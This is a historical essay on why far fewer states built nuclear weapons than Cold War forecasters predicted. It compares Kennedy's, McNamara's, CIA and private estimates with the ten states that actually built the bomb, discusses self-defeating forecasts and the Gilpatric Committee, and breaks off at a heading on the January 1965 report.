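# Predictions of rapid nuclear proliferation, and why far fewer states built the bomb

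## What counts as building the bomb, and who has done it

Nuclear proliferation here means the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. It does not include the growth of an existing arsenal, such as China's current build-up. American officials worried about other countries getting the bomb even before the United States tested its own in 1945. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only ten states have ever built them, and nine have them today, because South Africa dismantled its weapons.

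The gap between those figures needs explaining, and its size depends partly on what counts as "having the bomb."

### Material, test or weapon

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in a form usable in a bomb, so a state has to get one from another state or produce it in specialized plants, which are expensive, take years to build and are hard to hide. Getting this material is the main hurdle for a weapons program and gives outsiders their main chance to notice one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

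Since the material is the hard part, some analysts treat a state with enough of it for one bomb (a "significant quantity") as if it already had the bomb. The American official Laura Holgate described the work that remains once a state has the material as "basic chemistry, basic machinery, and a truck." Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, called states with this much material "virtual" nuclear weapon states. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, traces this view to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that a government able to assemble a weapon before anyone could react effectively has one.

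Hymans thinks this is badly wrong, and North Korea is his best evidence. In a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) in late 1993, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two weapons. They inferred this from the plutonium they thought it had produced. When North Korea tested a device in 2006, the yield was under one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT), by far the weakest first test of any state. In 2008 it handed over some 18,000 pages of technical records, which reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. So the agencies had probably been wrong about the plutonium, and they were also wrong to assume that having the material meant having a working bomb.

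Counting states by the nuclear material they hold also includes too many. Highly enriched uranium has civilian uses, including the production of medical isotopes. *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (Hamidi 2025) cites IAEA figures that states without nuclear weapons had 156 significant quantities of it under safeguards in 2022.

The older marker is the first nuclear test, which is public and hard to dispute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 uses this marker, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that legal definition, but a state can be nuclear-armed, meaning that it possesses nuclear weapons, without meeting it. A state can also build a bomb without testing it first, as the United States did with the type it dropped on Hiroshima.

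Efforts to stop the spread of the bomb can look like a success or a failure depending on whether one counts nuclear tests or fissile material. Hymans cites the analyst Joseph Cirincione, who praised the NPT as one of the most successful security pacts in history when he counted tests, but doubted that it could last when he counted material, with Japan's plutonium in mind.

### Stages on the way

Scholars who use statistics to study proliferation divide the path to a weapon into stages. A state explores when it studies the option of building a bomb, pursues when it works toward one, and acquires when it has one. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set using three such stages. PNNL, a US government laboratory, treated their categories as the "truth" when it checked its own forecasting model.

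The hardest distinction to draw is between exploring the option of a bomb and pursuing one. Sweden's military ran a covert nuclear weapons research program in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). The cabinet never decided to build a bomb, so the classification depends on how much weight one gives to the research and how much to the lack of a cabinet decision.

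Two further terms describe states that stop short of building a bomb. Latency is the technical ability to build one fairly quickly, without having done so. Hedging is deliberately keeping that ability so that the state could build a bomb quickly if it later decided to. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, lists hedging as one of four strategies for pursuing the bomb, which suggests that a state that hedges may not stop there.

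Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, define the categories more narrowly. They reserve "latency" for capabilities that accumulate without any plan for a weapon, and add a "threshold" category at the far end of hedging for states that could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. They give intent as much weight as speed. Japan could probably build a weapon within months and has had many of the necessary capabilities since the 1970s, but they see little public evidence of an active plan. Judged by speed alone, Japan would be close to Iran, which had amassed highly enriched uranium and whose officials talked openly about having the parts of a bomb.

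*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) gives examples of journalists, diplomats and scholars who exaggerated the number of states that could build a bomb quickly because they misread IAEA reports.

### Hard cases

Israel is the best-known problem case for identifying nuclear states by their tests. It has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but almost nobody doubts that it does. Hymans writes that Israel probably first had operational weapons in 1973, but possibly in 1967. Levite and Dalton report that as early as 1968, US intelligence believed Israel could finish a weapon by connecting the "last wires." Sources also disagree about whether Israel has ever tested one. Hymans writes that it apparently never has, while Hamidi refers to a clandestine test in September 1979 that has no official recognition.

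India did the reverse, testing a device long before it had an arsenal, so the date it became a nuclear power can be defensibly placed anywhere across a quarter of a century. In 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, a category that then included blasts for large construction projects. The yield was disappointing, perhaps two to four kilotons, and Hymans reports that Indian scientists thought another test necessary before any weapon could enter service. The scholar Itty Abraham, whom Hamidi discusses, dates India's arrival as a nuclear power to around 1986, when it could have used nuclear weapons in a war. Levite and Dalton place the decision to start manufacturing them in the late 1980s or early 1990s. India declared itself a nuclear weapon state only after its tests of 1998, a step that Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, says virtually no one expected. Even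 then, by Hymans's account, it needed at least another year of work before it could credibly claim a usable force.

A government's declarations also do little to settle whether it has built the bomb. Iran's president announced in 2010 that his country had become a "nuclear state," when it had enriched uranium but no bomb. North Korea declared itself a nuclear state in February 2005, a year and a half before its first test. Hamidi uses such cases to distinguish nuclear capability, which depends on equipment, from nuclear status, which depends on recognition by others. The distinction helps explain why governments argue over labels, but capability is the relevant measure for counting weapons.

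South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s without testing and dismantled it in the 1990s, so it counts as a builder but not a current possessor. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan count as neither. They had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and later gave them up. Ukrainian officials debated whether their country was the rightful owner, and counting every state that built or inherited weapons would give a total of thirteen. But a state does not necessarily possess the weapons on its territory. The American nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, for example, remain in US custody.

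### The ten builders

The table's test dates and warhead estimates come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. The dates for South Africa come from *Proliferation, Nuclear*, in the Encyclopedia of Military Science. The third column shows where the date of the first usable weapon would differ from the test date, or where there is no acknowledged test.

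| State | First test | First weapon, where different or disputed | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | | 5,042 |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | | 225 |
| France | 1960 | | 370 |
| China | 1964 | | 620 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | between 1967 and 1973 | 90 |
| India | 1974 | between about 1986 and 1999 | 190 |
| South Africa | none | 1980s | 0 |
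| Pakistan | 1998 | earlier, on some accounts | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | later, if the first test failed | 60 |

Pakistan's entry is based on Avner Cohen and Benjamin Frankel's argument, which Hymans summarizes, that the country had built an untested, unannounced arsenal well before 1998. North Korea's entry is based on Hymans's own judgment that its feeble 2006 explosion left it a non-nuclear state "in spite of itself."

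If we date each state's entry by its first test, or by its first weapon for Israel (taken as 1967) and South Africa, two states became nuclear-armed in the 1940s, one in the 1950s and three in the 1960s. One more did so in each decade from the 1970s through the 2000s, and none has since. Dating Israel's entry to 1973 instead moves one state from the 1960s to the 1970s but doesn't change the general picture.

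Five states built the bomb in the twenty years from 1945 through 1964, or one every four years. Five more have built it in the sixty-two years since, or about one every twelve. Four states had tested a weapon when Kennedy spoke, so even his lower figure meant eleven more in little over a decade, but no more than three states have built the bomb in any decade.

Proliferation has slowed, but ten events are not many to infer a trend from. If two more states built the bomb before 2030, the 2020s would have as many new nuclear states as the 1940s. The present lull is also not the longest if measured by first tests. Twenty years have passed since North Korea's, compared with twenty-four between India's and Pakistan's.

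The United States and Russia held almost 86 percent of the world's estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of the world's warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. The others were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The worldwide total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old weapons. The estimated usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads over the previous year, largely because of a reassessment of Russia's forces.

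All of these figures are estimates. Kristensen and Korda work from what they can observe of each state's forces and how much fissile material it has probably produced. They lost a source of official data on Russian and American deployments when the New START treaty expired in February 2026. Estimates can also differ widely depending on whether they count material as weapons. For North Korea, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, so an analyst who counted both would report about 90 or more.

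### The states that stopped short

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017), the fullest published chronology, lists thirty-one countries known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s, ten of which acquired deliverable weapons. Levite and Dalton also refer to some thirty states that explored the option, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s.

The number of countries that launched weapons programs is less settled, even within the same work. The summary at Harvard's Belfer Center puts it at seventeen. In the version at the James Martin Center, which published the paper jointly with Harvard, Bleek counts sixteen. Middlebury, the James Martin Center's parent institution, says drafts had circulated among quantitative scholars for several years, so the two totals may come from different drafts.

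With either total, fourteen or fifteen states considered the bomb but never launched a program to build it, and six or seven launched one but did not end up with a deliverable weapon. Most states that dropped out therefore did so before launching a program, and more than half of those that launched one succeeded. An explanation of the shortfall that covers only failed or thwarted programs leaves out the larger group of states that never started one.

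The size of that group depends on the coder's criteria. Australia took part in Britain's weapons work in the 1950s, but the project was British. Egypt had nuclear ambitions in the late 1950s and 1960s that never became a program. Both states are included if interest is enough, but not if the coder requires an independent national effort. For this reason, Bleek's paper lists plausible alternative codings, along with the places where it differs from other scholars' data.

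Thirty-one countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons at some point between 1939 and 2012, and ten of them went on to build them. Bleek's list also has thirty-one states, but it counts those that showed an interest in nuclear weapons, and a state can have either the interest or the necessary plants without the other. The number of countries that developed the capacity exceeds even Kennedy's upper figure, though they did so over seven decades rather than one.

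## What was predicted, and how the predictions fared

Kennedy was warning about the number of states that would have the bomb, not the number that could build one. At the end of the 1970s, only seven states had it, counting Israel and India. Much of the confusion about Cold War forecasts comes from mixing up these two numbers.

Most of the famous numbers from the period either describe what states could do or come with a condition, though people usually quote them as plain predictions. An estimate that Sweden could build a bomb within three years concerns its reactors and engineers, but predicting that it will build one also requires a judgment about what its cabinet wants. A conditional forecast describes what will happen unless someone acts, so if someone does act, a low count of nuclear states afterwards doesn't prove the forecaster wrong.

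### Kennedy's numbers

As a presidential candidate, Kennedy pointed to new inventions and predicted that, by the end of 1964, "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity, including Red China." He said this in his third televised debate with Richard Nixon, on October 13, 1960 (as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003).

His prediction was unconditional, but "nuclear capacity" is vague. He was nearly right if he meant the ability to build a bomb, since in 1963 US intelligence counted twelve states that either had nuclear weapons or had the resources to develop them within a decade. But only five states had tested a weapon by the end of 1964, so he was badly wrong if he meant actual weapons. He was right about China, which tested its first device in October 1964.

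President Kennedy made the better-known statement at a press conference on March 21, 1963. A reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests after years of failed talks in Geneva. Kennedy answered that he kept trying because he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20." He also saw "the possibility" that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

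The 1963 forecast was conditional on the test-ban talks failing. Later writers often omit this condition. For instance, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) replaces "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis when quoting the forecast.

Writers also disagree about whether Kennedy meant totals or additional states. "10 nuclear powers instead of 4" can only be a total, and the larger figures follow directly from it. Yusuf nevertheless says he predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear-armed states, and Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, describes the 1960 remark as a forecast of up to 20 new ones. Four states already had the bomb on both occasions, so both versions add four to his totals.

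There were five or six nuclear-armed states in 1970, depending on how one dates Israel's first weapon, and no more than seven in 1975. It is harder to say whether Kennedy was wrong, because his condition, a ban on all tests, was only partly met. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 still allowed underground tests. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), some of Kennedy's advisers weren't sure that such a treaty could hold back proliferation at all, but thought it "worth a try."

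### McNamara's memorandum and the estimate of June 1963

Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that Kennedy based his March warning on a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, had sent him a month earlier. The memorandum can't fully explain the warning, because Kennedy had used similar numbers in 1960, before McNamara was in office, and McNamara's number was lower. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, which would have made twelve in all. He added that many others could follow, since the cost of a weapon might fall "by a factor of 2 to 5 times."

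McNamara wrote two versions of the memorandum. Burr describes the first, from July 1962, in which McNamara estimated that up to sixteen countries would have the resources to produce and deliver nuclear weapons within ten years. He expected only a few of them to do it. The likely candidates were China, Israel, India and Sweden, and possibly South Africa, and he thought a Chinese bomb might put pressure on Japan and Australia. In the February 1963 version, the number of capable countries fell to eight because McNamara now counted only those that could test a device within six years.

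Both versions were also conditional, because they compared how far nuclear weapons would spread with and without a test ban. In the second, McNamara called a ban "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries small.

The second version also contained a table of nineteen countries, which Lavoy reproduces. It listed how many years each would need to conduct a first test and to be able to deliver a weapon by aircraft or missile, and rated each country's motivation to have one. For Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, McNamara gave no estimates of time and noted only that the Soviet Union prohibited them from having a weapon.

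The intelligence agencies gave their own view four months later in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a National Intelligence Estimate known as NIE 4-63. A version that the National Security Archive posted in 2005 still lacked the assessment of Israel's potential. Part of that assessment is readable in the fuller text that the CIA released in 2026.

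The agencies named eight countries with the money and facilities to develop nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them within a decade: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. McNamara's table put the same eight within six years of a test, and the years match too. Lavoy also gives a different list of eight from the memorandum, the states that McNamara thought might acquire weapons by 1973, with South Africa and Australia in place of Canada and Italy. This list resembles the states McNamara had singled out in 1962 as likely or under pressure, so it probably reflects his view of who might be tempted, while the table shows who was technically close.

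The table below compares McNamara's ratings with the agencies' judgments. The years count from a decision to build a bomb, except for China, which had already decided to build one.

| Country | Years to first test | Motivation (McNamara) | Agencies' judgment, June 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | program under way | tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low | unlikely to build | did not build |
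| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | will try, unless deterred from outside | built between 1967 and 1973 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | uncertain | did not build |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | no sign of plans for a weapon | did not build |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | unlikely while Nehru is in power | tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | low | highly unlikely to build | did not build |
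| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | unlikely within ten years | did not build |

McNamara's ratings of motivation were a more useful guide than his estimates of how soon each country could test, but people left them out when they repeated the number eight. China and Israel were at the top for motivation, and both built the bomb. Canada, which never built the bomb, ranked second by how soon it could test, ahead of Israel and India. The motivation ratings were imperfect too. McNamara rated West Germany's motivation above India's, and Egypt's as high as Israel's, although he thought Egypt was more than ten years from being able to act on it.

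The agencies did not expect most of their eight countries to build a bomb. They thought only China had started a weapons program, and they concluded that the bomb would not spread widely in the coming decade, although by their own figures a minimal program had become fairly cheap. They expected more and more countries to take civilian nuclear programs up to the threshold of a weapon and stay there, and they thought India and Sweden were already doing so.

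The agencies also warned that only time and "self-imposed restraints" kept the candidates other than China and Israel from having some kind of nuclear weapon, and that the number of nuclear-armed states could rise quickly if those restraints failed. This forecast was conditional, like Kennedy's, but he feared that the bomb would spread unless governments acted to stop it, while the agencies thought it would mostly not spread unless something changed.

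Ten years later China had the bomb, and Israel probably did. India tested a device in 1974, just after the forecast period ended. The forecast was good, but it was secret, so for decades the public knew Kennedy's figures and not the less alarming estimate his agencies made three months later.

### The estimates from 1957 to 1966

The agencies had been less calm in 1957, when their first estimate on the subject found that up to ten countries had the potential to make nuclear weapons. They were nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries" would have them within a decade. They gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb, the National Security Archive notes, and they didn't know that France had already made the basic decisions to build its own. According to Yusuf, they ranked China among the least likely candidates and thought it was more than ten years away from even starting a program.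 China's leaders had already decided to go ahead, and they tested a device seven years later.

The agencies dropped the blanket certainty in 1958 and became better at predicting China's progress. In 1960 they expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964. In April 1962 they thought technical trouble and the slowdown in Soviet aid might delay it several years past 1963. By June 1963 they thought the test was most likely in late 1964 or later, and it came in October 1964. They were partly lucky, because they had based the date on a reactor they thought would supply plutonium, but the Chinese device used highly enriched uranium.

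The Chinese test made the agencies more worried about other countries. Within days they put the chances at better than even that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons in the next few years. The National Security Archive says India took almost ten years to decide to produce and test a device. But Lavoy dates a covert Indian bomb program to the 1950s, and if that is right, the agencies were late to notice the program and expected results too soon. The CIA did worse on Israel. In December 1964 it wrote that Israel had probably decided against building nuclear weapons. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Israel had a working weapon by May 1967.

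The January 1966 estimate looks best in hindsight. The agencies judged India the most likely country to start a weapons program in the next several years and Israel the other serious contender. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the most likely to want the bomb in the following decade, but that all three would need "substantial outside help" to get it. All five countries except Egypt went on to build the bomb. As Lavoy points out, though, South Africa was much better able to build an arsenal by itself than the agencies thought.

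### The private forecasts

Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies for most of this period. The lists that follow come from Yusuf's survey of their forecasts.

The most systematic early attempt was a 1960 study for the National Planning Association, a private American research group. The study used measures of industry and technology to identify countries that could make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. It listed twelve: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, Japan, Sweden, India, Italy and Switzerland. Fourteen more countries fell into two lower groups, which lacked either the technical staff or the money.

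Only three of the twelve countries ever built a bomb. The study assessed their capability to build one, so it was not necessarily wrong about the other nine. A bigger problem is that it put Israel in none of its three groups, although Israel had a weapon within seven to thirteen years of the study.

A list of countries able to build nuclear weapons becomes a forecast if one assumes that every country able to build them will. The British politician Denis Healey, later defense secretary, expressed this assumption in 1960 when he wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" after gaining the ability. Canada, at least, was already an exception. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1962), by Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, dated Canada's ability to build a bomb to 1957, and Canada had not built one.

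Beaton and Maddox were relatively optimistic. They listed ten countries with the year in which each could have a bomb, from Canada in 1957 to Australia in 1971, and noted each country's mood and general position. They thought the right incentives could persuade most of them to abstain, and pointed to India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as countries that could build the bomb and had chosen not to. Sweden and Canada never built one, but India and Israel later did. In their notes, they described only India and Israel as "creating" an option, and called only China's mood nuclear. Of the ten countries, only those three went on to build the bomb.

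After the Chinese test, Beaton changed his mind. In *Must the Bomb Spread?* (1966), he thought eight more states could join the nuclear club between 1975 and 1985: Canada, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. He thought the total could reach thirty-two by 1995, though he acknowledged that arms control agreements could change this. Yusuf considers this perhaps the most pessimistic scenario of the Cold War. According to Gard, a committee appointed by President Johnson had already warned in January 1965 that the world was close to a point of no return. In 1995 there were at most eight nuclear-armed states, counting Pakistan, which had not yet tested a weapon.

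India's nuclear test in 1974 prompted more predictions of rapid proliferation. In a secret study the following year, the CIA named ten further countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. The study saw "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation" and said policy could at most "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts." Two of the ten countries, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build the bomb.

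The CIA considered motives in 1975, and its list still did worse than the one from 1963. This suggests that ignoring motives was not the only reason forecasters went wrong. A country can have a reason to want the bomb but stronger reasons not to build it.

In 1977, Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains in which one country's bomb might lead to the next. One started with India and ran through Pakistan and Iran to the Arab states and Israel, and perhaps to Brazil and Argentina. Another ran through Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The other three covered South America, the Middle East (starting with Libya), and a group of American allies and Asian states from Japan to Spain. The chains include twenty-two countries. India and Israel had already built nuclear explosives by then, and of the other twenty, only Pakistan has done so since.

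### The score

In the next table, a listed state counts as having built the bomb even if it did so after the forecaster's deadline. The last column shows states that were not on the list and first built or tested a bomb after the forecast.

| Forecast | What it claimed | States listed | Listed and built | Built later, not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | could build within 5 years | 12 | France, China, India | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea; South Africa (in a lower group) |
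| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | could build by dates up to 1971 | 10 | China, India, Israel | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea |
| McNamara, February 1963, as listed by Lavoy | might build by 1973 | 8 | China, India, Israel, South Africa | Pakistan, North Korea |
| CIA, June 1963 | could build within 10 years | 8 | China, India, Israel | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Intelligence estimate, January 1966 | serious contender, or likely to want the bomb | 5 | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa | North Korea |
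| Beaton, 1966 | could build by 1995 | 24 | Pakistan, South Africa | India, Israel, North Korea |
| CIA study, 1975 | had the means and the incentive | 10 | Pakistan, South Africa | North Korea |
| Dunn and Overholt, 1977 | might build if others did | 20, besides India and Israel | Pakistan | South Africa, North Korea |

Beaton's row in the table may be unfair to him. His twenty-four names and the five existing nuclear powers make twenty-nine, so his total of thirty-two leaves room for three more, and India and Israel are obvious candidates. The 1966 estimate also mentioned Australia, Switzerland, Taiwan and Indonesia as more distant possibilities, and including them lowers its score from four out of five to four out of nine. It also had the advantage of coming after the Chinese test, when Israel's reactor was no longer a secret.

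Forecasters named forty-two states between 1960 and 1977. That total includes the lower groups and all nineteen countries in McNamara's table, and it counts the two Germanys separately. Six of the forty-two built the bomb. Nobody predicted that all of them would, but anyone who read the lists the way Healey read the early record would have expected something close to that.

### Where the forecasters went wrong, and where they didn't

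Yusuf thinks the main error before 1964 was to treat technology as the driving force and neglect intent. This was an easy mistake because the first nuclear powers were all advanced industrial states. China's test exposed it. China was poorer and technically weaker than Canada, Sweden or West Germany, but its leaders were far more determined to get the bomb. After 1964 forecasters turned to developing countries, but their estimates of intent could still change greatly on little evidence. In the 1970s some commentators thought Japan was certain to build nuclear weapons unless the United States renewed its promise of protection. By the early 1980s most expected it not to build them.

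American intelligence analysts came to a similar view of their own record in a 1985 review that Lavoy quotes. They concluded that the incentives for developing countries to move toward the bomb "have not been as strong as once thought," and that almost every change over the previous decade had raised the cost of a weapon or reduced what a government could expect to gain from it.

Forecasters also relied heavily on the plausible idea of a chain reaction, in which a state whose rival gets the bomb has a new reason to want one, and if it builds one, its other rivals have a reason too. In 1963 the agencies thought that Sweden's decision on the bomb would depend largely on how many other countries went ahead, and that Egypt would almost certainly try to offset an Israeli bomb. In 1966 they discussed such chain reactions as a "snowball effect."

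One chain did run roughly as expected. China tested in 1964, India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. In 1965, State Department analysts had written that Pakistan would probably follow India and look to China for help. But the chain took thirty-four years, and it stopped with Pakistan. The Egyptian link failed much earlier. Lavoy reports that President Nasser threatened to develop nuclear weapons and asked the Soviet Union and China for some, but they refused, and Egypt gave up the attempt after its defeat in the 1967 war. Forecasters were right that a rival's bomb creates pressure, but they wrongly assumed that each link would hold. Even if every step in a chain of five is more likely than not, the whole chain usually isn't. At 70 percent a step, it would run to the end about one time in six.

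Forecasters also often got the dates wrong, in both directions. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Its 1957 forecast for China and its 1964 forecast for Israel were also too late, and in 1966 it underestimated how much South Africa could do alone. It expected an Indian bomb too early, and private forecasters were far too early in predicting bombs for Canada, Sweden, Italy and West Germany, which never built any. The cases are few, but they suggest that forecasters tended to underestimate governments that had decided to build the bomb and overestimate those that hadn't.

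The forecasters got some important things right. Almost none of them expected a new nuclear power to match the American or Soviet arsenals, and none has. In 1963 the agencies predicted that many countries would come close to a weapon without building one, which describes the following decades well. The Cold War lists scored here include countries as unlikely as Denmark and Venezuela but omit North Korea, the last state to have built the bomb. For these lists, Yusuf is therefore too generous in crediting forecasters with naming every eventual nuclear-armed state as a suspect, though not at the right time.

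## Whether the alarm defeated its own forecast

A forecast can turn out false because people believed it. If the radio warns of a traffic jam on one bridge and enough drivers switch to another, the jam never forms. Kennedy's warning about the bomb may have been self-defeating in this way. He gave it while arguing for a treaty, and over the next five years the United States did much more to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

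In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy", but he is better known for describing the opposite in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). That paper starts from W. I. Thomas's remark that situations people define as real have real consequences. In a bank run, for example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

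Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into steps. Someone holds a belief and acts on it, and the action makes the belief true. He adds a counterfactual test, which is that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs sets self-defeating forecasts aside, but his scheme works for them if the last step is reversed. Applied to the nuclear forecasts, it gives four conditions:

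1. People with the power to act believed the forecast.
2. They acted because they believed it.
3. Their action worked.
4. The bomb would otherwise have spread roughly as predicted.

Biggs points out that people caught up in a self-fulfilling prophecy misread it, because they assume, for example, that a bank ruined by a run was failing all along. When a predicted danger does not arrive, people can wrongly conclude that it was never real, or wrongly credit the warning with preventing something that was never going to happen. The small number of nuclear-armed states fits either conclusion, so testing whether the warnings limited proliferation requires evidence of what officials believed, what they did about it, and when.

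### Sharing the bomb with friends

Kennedy's forecast changed American policy less than one might expect. Nicholas Miller's *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015) reports that in July 1963, four months after the press conference, Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to avoid any clause that would stop the United States from giving nuclear weapons to France. His administration also refused to give up the multilateral force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO allies would control jointly.

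Eisenhower had unveiled the plan at the end of his presidency, hoping it would grow into a European force that could fire without American consent. Kennedy insisted on an American veto. He privately considered the force "a façade" with little military value, but thought it would help keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Soviet government thought it would instead bring the Germans closer to controlling nuclear weapons. In 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Then and Now*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk showed the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a draft nonproliferation agreement that would not have prohibited the force. Gromyko rejected it without consulting Moscow.

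Some American officials even thought a few more nuclear-armed states would be useful. In 1959 Eisenhower said he could imagine nothing worse than Israel and Egypt having the bomb, but was willing to consider giving nuclear information to West Germany. In 1961 the State Department's head of policy planning proposed helping India build a weapon so that a friendly Asian country would "beat Communist China to the punch." As late as June 1964, Rusk asked colleagues whether anyone had seriously looked at giving India nuclear weapons if China got them. Miller calls this approach selective proliferation. It made sense only if arming one friendly country would not lead several unfriendly ones to get the bomb too.

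### The committee and its advisers

China's test on October 16, 1964 made that assumption much harder to defend. China was the first nuclear-armed state in its region, which gave its neighbors new reasons to want a bomb. Because China was poor, other poor countries could also think a bomb was within reach. In August, expecting a test soon, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had warned of a world with "ten and then possibly twenty" nuclear-armed states.

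Johnson told his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that he wanted a "higher-level, harder look at the problem of nuclear spread." In November he appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, usually called the Gilpatric Committee after its chairman, Roswell Gilpatric, who had recently been deputy secretary of defense. The other nine members were Arthur Dean, Allen Dulles, Alfred Gruenther, George Kistiakowsky, John McCloy, James Perkins, Arthur Watson, William Webster and Herbert York. Dulles had run the CIA, and McCloy chaired the Council on Foreign Relations.

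The members considered four options. They could accept further spread or even encourage it in selected countries, continue to oppose it when that required little sacrifice, accept substantial sacrifices and risks to stop it, or make stopping it the first aim of American foreign policy, including by rolling back existing arsenals. Gilpatric told the first meeting that some people in the government wondered whether proliferation was inevitable and, in some cases, desirable.

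In *Program to Limit the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1964), William Foster, who headed the arms control agency, ranked a nonproliferation agreement and a ban on all nuclear tests above every other measure. He named the multilateral force and the question of whether China had to take part as the two main obstacles to a deal with Moscow. He also challenged his colleagues' argument for the force, writing that if India, Israel, Japan or Sweden got the bomb, West Germany would feel that a share in a fleet had made it a second-class power, and the force would no longer satisfy it.

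In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Walt Rostow (1964), who by then ran policy planning at the State Department, suggested that Washington work on governments one at a time. He thought that every government weighed similar reasons. National pride, a place in top-level diplomacy, influence over a superpower ally, and insurance in case that ally failed all favored building a bomb. The reasons against were the cost, the danger of becoming a nuclear target, trouble with neighbors, a general dislike of nuclear weapons, and the risk that an ally would feel less bound to help. Rostow wanted Washington to find out how each government weighed these reasons and then try to shift the balance.

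The results varied a good deal by country. Rostow thought Israel's motives were almost purely military, and that only its relationship with the United States seriously held it back. India had stronger security reasons than Britain, France or China because it had no firm ally, but cost also mattered a great deal. He doubted that arms control alone would persuade anyone for long unless Washington and Moscow made serious progress. This was more careful than the way most forecasters judged intentions at the time. But Rostow left out West Germany as too complex for an exploratory paper, although it was central to much of the argument over the multilateral force.

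Gilpatric rejected the country-by-country approach. Early in December he wrote that exceptions "would frustrate the entire objective," because an Indian bomb could lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian one, then an Israeli one, while a Japanese bomb could lead Germany and Italy to build their own. Rusk and his deputy, George Ball, disagreed. They wanted to keep the multilateral force and perhaps set up a stock of American weapons in Asia for India or Japan to draw on. Rusk told the committee in January that nonproliferation was "not the overriding element" in American foreign relations. Gilpatric asked him how they could decide case by case when each case affected the others so much.

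McNamara had earlier liked the idea of an Asian force, but on the same day he sided with Gilpatric. He now thought selective proliferation would be impossible to control. The historian Hal Brands, whose work Miller draws on, considers this briefing decisive for the committee.

The members also had calmer advice, which they largely set aside. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA told them in a December background paper that the odds were better than even that Sweden would not start a weapons program that decade.

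### The report of January 1965

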